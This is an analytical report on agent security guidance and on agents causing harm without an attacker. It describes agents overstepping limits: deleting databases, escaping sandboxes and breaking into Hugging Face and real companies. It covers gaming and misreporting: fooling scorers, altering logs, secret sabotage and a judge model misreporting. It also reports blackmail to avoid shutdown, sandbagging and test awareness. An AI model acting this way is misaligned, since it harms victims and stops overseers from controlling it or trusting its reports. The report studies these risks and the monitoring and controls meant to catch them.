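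That may change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, which covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. Future work includes updating the NIST incident guide that uses the definition Anthropic and Microsoft criticised. NIST is therefore starting to consider agents that cause harm unprompted when it plans for incidents, but the draft taxonomy for machine-learning security it released a week later (NIST, 2026) still focuses on attacks on agents.

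### What the replies said about uncompromised models

NIST specifically asked about uncompromised models that game specifications or pursue misaligned objectives. Neither subject is among the ten main points that Wallsten and Oh Lam draw from the more than 80 replies. Individual commenters may have discussed them at length, but they evidently weren't a common theme. Commenters agreed that prompt injection was the most important threat.

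NIST published its summary of the replies, AI 800-5, in May 2026. In it, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

Harm without an attacker comes up mainly as a question of reliability. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and called for standard ways to test this. If the shop's agent handled 400 complaints a day, it would fail on average once every two and a half days at 99.9% reliability and once every 250 days at 99.999%.

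The Frontier Model Forum calls for more reliable agents in high-stakes settings. It notes that agents can show complex behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed, but its warning about poor configuration is again about attacks, because a bad setup can turn a small manipulation into a much larger breach.

Reliability tests would help with model errors, since a shop could compare agents by how often they refund the wrong item. They are less useful for misalignment, because a failure rate doesn't show whether an agent misread a rule or avoided it. An agent could also get a better score than it deserves by behaving better during tests, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn may happen.

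### Different meanings of "rogue"

A customer who compared the guidance documents by their headings would think they agreed far more than they do, because similar terms cover different risks. OWASP's "rogue agents" may conceal what they are doing, but Microsoft's explanation of the same entry doesn't mention concealment. Google's "rogue actions" include unintentional mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "rogue agents" for compromised agents that spread false information or malicious plans to others.

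The six agencies discuss misalignment under "behaviour risks" instead. In their example of specification gaming, an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. They also warn of "strategic deception", in which an AI system gives false information or hides its abilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or find a security flaw and conceal it. Microsoft and Google don't give customers anything this explicit.

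CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, about four months before OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents. Several of its controls would help with a misaligned agent. The guidance says developers should test for specification gaming and vary the timing and conditions of their tests. It also says agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs or change their own privileges. Operators should monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and the system should automatically restrict an agent that behaves unexpectedly.

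Even so, the agencies' examples are mostly about attackers. In their scenario for behaviour risks, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. This is an example of a confused deputy, and readers learn little from it about how an agent might deceive its operator.

The agencies are also much more cautious than the providers about where to use agents, saying organisations should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. AWS and Google use refund agents as examples, and Microsoft discusses agents that make financial transactions, though it urges care. To follow the agencies' advice, the shop would have to decide whether its refunds are low-risk. A single $38 refund probably is, but permission to issue 400 a day may not be.

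### Failures among several agents

Suppose the shop divides the refund job among three agents. One reads complaints, another decides what to refund, and the third makes the payment. A shopper who bought two $38 kettles writes that one is cracked. The reading agent mistakenly reports that both are cracked, so the deciding agent approves $76. The paying agent checks that this is no more than the order's price and pays it. The last two agents acted correctly on the information they had.

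Anthropic describes how an attacker could exploit this trust. An agent is likely to trust a report from another agent more than text from a web page, so a hidden instruction becomes more credible when one agent passes it to the next. If one agent delegates a task to a second, and the second calls a third, it also isn't clear whose credentials the third should use. Anthropic says there is no established way to verify what agents pass to each other, and thinks it is too early to prescribe a design. It says using several agents can also improve security, because one agent can read untrusted content while another holds the permissions.

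Li and colleagues use the term "implicit delegation" for cases where one agent indirectly triggers another's actions without a clear chain of authorisation. Anthropic's incident agent did something like this openly when it asked another agent to write a fix. An ordinary permission check might have allowed each agent's actions separately, even if no one had decided that the first agent should be able to get code changed.

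Failures can also spread without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a small flaw in how agents coordinate makes them repeatedly redo their plans and hand vague tasks to one another. The extra traffic strains the system, parts of it fail, and some agents invent results that others accept as true. A malicious or misconfigured tool makes things worse only after these failures.

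Microsoft addresses this mainly with agent identities and the logs that go with them. At the shop, the logs could show that the mistake about the kettles began with the reading agent, but they wouldn't prevent the $76 refund. To prevent it, the deciding agent would need to check the original complaint, which would undo some of the benefit of keeping that agent away from text written by strangers.

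### What agent products disclose

Customers who want to check a product against these risks would often find little public information. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agent products, as they stood at the end of 2025, for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for public information on eight safety topics for each product and found none in 135 of 240 cases. Twenty-five products had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about outside testing.

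Enterprise platforms disclosed the least, with information missing in 66% of cases, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight topics. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the gaps are larger among companies that build on these providers' models.

The two groups also mean different things by safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards that cover alignment and catastrophic risks, while enterprise platforms mostly discuss compliance and data security. Only four of the 30 products had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A business could therefore buy an agent that has a security certificate and runs on a model with a long alignment report, and still not know whether anyone had tested how the agent and model behave together.

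Staufer and colleagues used public information and companies' comments and didn't test the products, so "none found" doesn't mean that a company did no testing. They contacted every company, but only four offered substantive comments. They also left out development toolkits that require software engineering, so the results don't show how well the shop could document an agent it had built itself. The results are almost a year old, so they don't include OpenAI's monitoring.

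### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks, including OWASP's guidance on agents and several NIST documents, on how well each covers 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The worst-covered of nine categories was non-determinism, which means that an agent may act differently when it gets the same request twice. On a scale of 1 to 3, the frameworks averaged 1.231 for non-determinism and 1.340 for data leakage.

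These scores depend on a list of threats that AI largely wrote. The researchers had a model read a long technical description of agent systems and propose about 1,700 candidate threats. One certified professional did the initial review, removing or revising redundant or mistaken threats. The researchers also told the model to explain how each threat differed from those facing a single AI system, so a low score doesn't show that a framework would serve the shop's single refund agent badly.

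The main result is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues rank OWASP's guidance first, with 65.3% coverage, but say that no framework covers a majority of any single category. These claims can't both be true if coverage means the share of threats a framework addresses. The percentage may instead be a share of the maximum score of 3, since 65.3% of that is about 1.96, just under their minimum average of 2. If so, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33%, or 1 out of 3.

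The finding about non-determinism is still plausible, because most of these lists cover what somebody might do to an agent. If the refund agent picks the right kettle on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday, after two identical complaints, there may be no attack or faulty setting to list.

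## Harm by agents that nobody attacked

Agents have deleted data, caused an outage and broken into other companies' systems without an attacker directing them. The incidents below date from 2025 and 2026. They don't establish how common this kind of harm is, because nobody knows how many similar incidents go unreported.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software, but the agent could still write to the production database and deleted the live data in it.

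Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). Afterwards the agent reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up this claim or lacked information about the recovery options.

Tom's Hardware quoted the agent as saying that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and violated explicit instructions. This apparent confession is poor evidence of deliberate misalignment, because a model can write a plausible account of its motives whether or not the account is true. Knowing disobedience is possible but unproven. The agent may simply have lost track of the freeze, and a model error would explain both the deletion and the false statement about recovery.

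Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion regardless of what caused the agent to attempt it. AWS wouldn't have counted the code freeze as a security control because it existed only as an instruction.

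### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

AWS had an incident of its own in December 2025, a month after it published its Scoping Matrix. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system, according to GeekWire. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem without supervision, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Kiro had an operator's permissions and that nobody else had to review its changes.

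Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", as quoted by The Stack. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

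Without Kiro's instructions and reasoning, it is hard to tell whether this was a model error or an unintended means. Rebuilding an environment is a reasonable way to fix some faults, so Kiro may have misjudged how long the service would be down. Or it may have expected the downtime and chosen a repair that its engineers would have rejected. Neither account suggests that Kiro knowingly broke a rule or hid what it did.

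A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, and a reviewer would probably have stopped it. AWS recommends both to customers. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Seven months later, OpenAI's agents did something much harder to explain as a mistake. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult cybersecurity tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were allowed to attack test software inside a sandbox. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access, and had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers.

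According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited flaws in its research systems to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

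Most of the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would check how they got the answers. They also worked on altering the records of their own actions. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

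This is strong evidence of deliberate misalignment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. Their investigation included only six days at OpenAI and mostly covered one week of events, but OpenAI's own account supports their conclusion. It quotes one agent reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then deciding to continue for the sake of a solution. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part.

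In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. That is only slightly reassuring for the shop, because its $100 approval limit is also an automated check. An agent that splits a refund to stay under the limit is doing something similar on a much smaller scale.

OpenAI blames four patterns of misalignment: the agents cheated to complete tasks, kept going when tasks looked impossible, communicated without authorisation and adopted each other's goals. Training had sometimes rewarded complicated cheating, which may have made it more likely. In one case an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, though the other agent had no authority to give it.

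The sandbox, the main external control, failed because the agents found flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Monitoring might have limited the damage, because OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No such monitoring was running on these tests. Staff also missed earlier chances to intervene. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

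A customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The customer's task also matters. OpenAI now rewards models during training for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. The shop can similarly give its agent an acceptable way to give up by telling it to hand complaints it can't resolve to a clerk.

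### Claude outside the simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the test environment.

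The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but didn't stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Suspected it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself it was in a simulation |
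| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

For most of each run, the models were acting on false information from Anthropic, so the early part of each attack was closer to a model error, though people made the first mistake. Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse. Anthropic had told it to attack and hadn't limited where it could look, so it broke no explicit instruction by carrying on, and Anthropic found no concealment. The evidence therefore supports unintended means rather than deliberate misalignment, although that distinction would do little to excuse a human tester who knowingly kept attacking a real company.

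Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It later called Claude's actions "misaligned", though narrow in scope and unlikely to arise in ordinary use. Mythos 5 had still taken offensive actions after Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, which suggests that the false information doesn't fully explain the attack.

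Checking the connection before the tests would have prevented these incidents. A network rule that blocked outside addresses would also have prevented them, even with the misleading prompt. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built to check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A larger search later brought the total to four incidents, all in environments from the same supplier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

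In May 2026, METR also published a report on agents that AI companies use internally, with information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

### Experiments on single agents

Researchers can study an agent's reasons more closely in a simulation, where they can change one detail and run it again. Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In its best-known scenario, an agent with access to company email learned that someone planned to shut it down and found a secret it could use against that person. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The researchers designed the artificial setting to put the model in a dilemma,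 so the figure is weak evidence of how often an office agent would blackmail anyone.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic thinks the earlier models misbehaved largely because their safety training was mostly chats without tools. Training an experimental model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the test only reduced misalignment from 22% to 15%. Adding the reasons for the good behaviour reduced it to 3%.

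A model can also pass this test without being safe elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. A provider could therefore fix the publicized example and leave related problems in place.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, an AI lab is about to run an experiment to which the agent has objected. The researchers counted how often each model sabotaged the experiment secretly, and how often it interfered without permission but told the team. In another, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up files that show a suspicious payment to himself. There they counted how often the model altered the records in a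 way that could hide evidence. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 for eight of the models:

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference | Altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |

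The first column is the clearest evidence of deliberate misalignment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job openly would only lead the team to restart it, so it changed a file to make the experiment do nothing and reported success. It admitted this only when questioned directly. In the last column, an agent that alters records for a dishonest founder is obeying its user, so that column measures something other than deliberate misalignment.

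Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so a model's low score may mean only that they didn't find its weakness. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 sabotage runs, the output also mentioned that the run might be a test.

In their third experiment, which bears directly on the providers' advice, the researchers asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. When told that this answer would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74.4% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the rate fell to 3.3%. A stricter definition of following instructions lowered the Claude models' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%, partly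 because some of them declined to answer.

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic offer or use AI models that check an agent's actions. The experiment suggests that such a checker may sometimes misreport those actions because of the outcome its report would lead to. The effect may be small or absent in a refund check, which is much less morally charged than the cases in the experiment.

### Why teams can be less safe

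Microsoft recommends several narrow agents instead of one "everything agent", which limits what each can damage. But in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that a team often makes less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. They compared one coding agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. No agent was hostile, and all had the same goal.

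In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose between treating enough patients and staying within budget. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment, the average across all 100 patients would be at least $1,080, before counting the cost of discharging the others.

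With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, which would mean missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models weren't consistently worse, however. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

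Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to about 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task. A Claude model identified the behaviours in the transcripts, which adds some uncertainty.

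Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. If the shop divided its refund job among three agents, it could make one of them responsible for the final refund.

The study covers only Claude models and tasks with no fully satisfactory solution, so ordinary office work might produce smaller gaps. OpenAI's agents also failed in almost the opposite way from the coders, who stuck too closely to their assigned parts. Many of OpenAI's agents abandoned their own tasks to help a group they weren't supposed to have joined.

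### User error or model behaviour

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage follows from AWS's approach to security. That approach treats the model as an untrusted component and relies on limits around it for safety, so any serious accident means that somebody set the limits wrongly. Under the usual division of duties, the customer sets them. If the model's behaviour were considered the cause instead, the provider would have something to fix.

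At Amazon, the customer and the provider were the same company, but the label still mattered because Amazon sells Kiro to others. According to The Decoder, Amazon told reporters that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Another tool or a person with the same permissions could indeed have deleted the environment, but Kiro reportedly chose to delete it, whereas an ordinary tool does so because a person tells it to.

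Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If engineers with the same excess permissions caused outages as often as agents did, those permissions would be mostly to blame. If agents caused many more outages, better permissions would still be the quickest remedy, but calling the agent's involvement a coincidence would be misleading.

Amazon's internal view seems to have been less settled. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a March 2026 meeting in Amazon's retail business mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of outages, and listed new uses of AI that lacked established safeguards. The reference to AI later disappeared from the note, according to CNBC, as cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon said that only one of the incidents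 involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

An incident can be both a permissions fault and a fault in the agent's behaviour, because the agent had the permissions to do the damage and also tried to do it. A company can treat an incident as a permissions fault without blaming the customer, as Replit did when its chief executive accepted responsibility and fixed the permissions. But a provider that recorded every incident only as a permissions fault might never check whether other customers' agents behave the same way, or change the model's training.

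European regulators are considering how far the developers are responsible for the test incidents. In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said it had sent only these requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

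Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. People who described the Commission's plans said the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The research exemption would be a weaker defence if an agent did the same thing while working for a paying customer.

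## Whether limits on actions also protect against a misaligned agent

Tighter limits, such as Replit's separate databases, would have prevented several of these incidents, whatever the agents' reasons. This suggests a defence of the providers that tell customers little about misalignment. A model can do harm only when software turns its text into an action. If every action has to pass an external control that applies the same rule to mistakes, attacks and deliberate evasion, customers don't need to know which of these they are dealing with. Similarly, a bank's limit on how much cash a teller can hand out protects it from both careless and dishonest tellers.

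Among the five companies, AWS comes closest to this argument with its "security box". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, make a broader case for putting control first. They see the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as security failures, though they agree that the incidents also involved failures of alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and say that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

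### Where the argument holds

Customers rarely find out why an agent did something, but a spending cap works whether or not they know. It also works before anyone has seen the agent fail, and against causes nobody has thought of yet. If the shop limited its refund agent's payments only after learning whether the agent was mistaken or misaligned, it could lose a lot of money first.

This defence depends on how well the controls work, though. Kapoor and Narayanan say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem that will get harder as agents become more capable. They want more research, more usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models.

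The claim that a control works the same way whatever the agent's reasons also holds only for a single request. Suppose a control stops 99 of every 100 harmful payments. If the payments are random mistakes, about one in 100 will get through. But an agent determined to make a payment can try something else after a refusal, so its chance of success may be much higher than 1%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this kind of persistence in a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying. OpenAI found that checking each action separately could miss what a series of actions was leading to. It paused employees' access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can pause the work.

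OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the new model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. Tighter limits might have reduced the harm even if nobody knew about the memory problem, but OpenAI had to identify the problem before it could train the model to overcome it.

### Capping a refund and capping a day

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agent can now issue 2,000 refunds a day. The shop caps each refund at $100, and the cap never fails. The agent could still pay out $200,000 in a day (2,000 × $100) to shoppers who are owed nothing.

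A daily total would limit the loss more tightly. If genuine refunds average $38, the shop needs to pay about $76,000 a day, and it might set the total at $90,000 to allow for busy days. That cuts the worst case by more than half, but it doesn't ensure that any refund is correct. The agent could pay the whole $90,000 to the wrong people, and honest shoppers would then have to wait until the next day. It could also stay within the total while paying every genuine refund plus $14,000 a day that nobody was owed, which would cost the shop $420,000 over 30 days.

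A lower total would reduce that loss but delay more genuine refunds. A refund tool that looks up the order and its price would work better, but it still couldn't confirm that the kettle arrived cracked, because the shop has only the shopper's word.

Caps on payments also don't stop the agent from wrongly refusing refunds. If the shop told the agent to keep costs down, it might reject honest complaints. Payments would then fall, so the agent would seem to be doing well.

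### Harm in permitted work

An agent can do harm through work it has permission to do. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to rewrite its refund software. A permission check can confirm that the agent edited only that software, but it wouldn't show whether the new code calculates refunds correctly. If the code underpaid every refund by 1%, a shopper owed $38 would lose 38 cents and probably wouldn't notice. At 2,000 such refunds a day, shoppers would lose about $277,000 a year in total. Tests and careful code review might reveal the fault because they check the quality of the work, which limits on access don't do.

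Advice is even harder to limit. If a manager asks an agent which of two suppliers is more reliable, the agent only needs to read some files and write an answer. If the answer is wrong, the manager signs a contract with the less reliable supplier, which the manager is authorized to do.

Either kind of harm could come from an ordinary mistake or from a misaligned model. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some models secretly changed code or mislabelled data they had been asked to work on. Anthropic has considered whether its models might sabotage organisations that use them. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) listed ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, including by sabotaging research at other AI developers and decisions in major governments.

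In its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that models writing large amounts of critical code for AI developers or governments might insert security vulnerabilities or manipulate decisions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic argued in the same report that Opus 4.6 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. Still, a model already allowed to write an organisation's code would need no extra permission to put a vulnerability in it.

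A limit set by one customer also doesn't account for losses at the others. If 10,000 shops ran agents on the same model, and each lost $50 a day to the same fault, they would lose $500,000 a day in total. None would come near its own daily limit, and many wouldn't notice. Unlike 10,000 human clerks, copies of one model can all start making the same mistake after an update. Only the provider is likely to see the pattern, whether the cause is an error or misalignment.

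### What 300 correct refunds prove

AWS suggests giving an agent more autonomy once it has a good enough record, without saying how good. Suppose a shop clerk checks 300 of the agent's refunds and finds nothing wrong. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but if it were 1%, the chance of 300 correct refunds in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The shop can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%.

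Even a failure rate of 1% would mean 100 wrong refunds in the next 10,000. With a cap of $100 per refund, they could cost the shop up to $10,000.

A longer record would lower the bound. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound is three divided by the number of actions without a failure, so the shop would need about 3,000 correct refunds to bring it down to 0.1%. The agent could issue that many in a day and a half, but if a proper check took two minutes, a clerk would need 100 hours to check them all.

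This calculation assumes that later refunds will resemble the earlier ones. A record from March, when most complaints were about kettles, may be a poor guide to December, when people return gifts they didn't buy. A new model can also change an agent's behaviour, as it did with Anthropic's incident agent. OpenAI says test conditions never perfectly match actual use. The shop can partly deal with this by starting a new record whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or duties.

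The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. This is usually reasonable for ordinary mistakes. An agent that confuses two kettles will probably confuse them just as often when a clerk will check the result.

This assumption fails if the agent is deliberately misaligned. An agent that knowingly acts against its instructions has a reason to behave well while people are deciding how much freedom to give it. The shop would be using the record of 300 refunds to decide that it could stop reviewing refunds in advance, but that record would show only how the agent behaves under review. Checking another 30,000 refunds in the same way wouldn't show how it behaves without review.

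*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make good test results hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Customers could expect some of the improvement to carry over to their own work if it came from training, but they might see none of it if it came from awareness of the test.

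Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them.

A record from real use avoids some of these problems. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it based its confidence partly on the weeks when people had used the model without a major incident. That record is more informative than a clean result in a test the model might have recognised. But it depends on somebody noticing incidents, which is less likely if the model is hiding them.

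The shop could improve its record by continuing to check refunds after it stopped approving them in advance. If it chose 5% at random after the agent had paid them, the agent couldn't know which refunds a clerk would examine. At 2,000 refunds a day, that would be 100 checks a day, or 300 in three days. The sample could still miss an agent that misbehaved only in rare situations, but it would show how the agent behaved when nobody had to approve the payment first.

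### The companies' own agents

Anthropic relies on more than limits when it assesses agents it runs itself. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Two are about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The others include claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered.

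Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards also depends on the kind of misalignment. It considers them likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model has hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment runs through all of the model's behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a control works equally well whatever the cause.

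The report separately assesses "diffuse sandbagging", in which an agent deliberately does worse work than it could, spread over many tasks. As with the wrongly refused refunds, the harm comes from work the agent fails to do properly, and there may be no forbidden action to block.

Anthropic's safeguards for internal agents include sandboxes, reviews of code changes, classifiers that can block actions, and monitoring after the fact. But thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its advanced agents. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

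Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

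Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. METR still knew more about Anthropic's monitoring than a customer knows about most providers' controls, and it didn't think the safeguards were the main reason the risk was low.

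OpenAI, too, says its safeguards combine monitoring and alignment with security measures that limit what its systems can reach (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how OpenAI applies these protections in three stages. It contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when employees use them, and protects against "misuse and misalignment at scale" when customers do.

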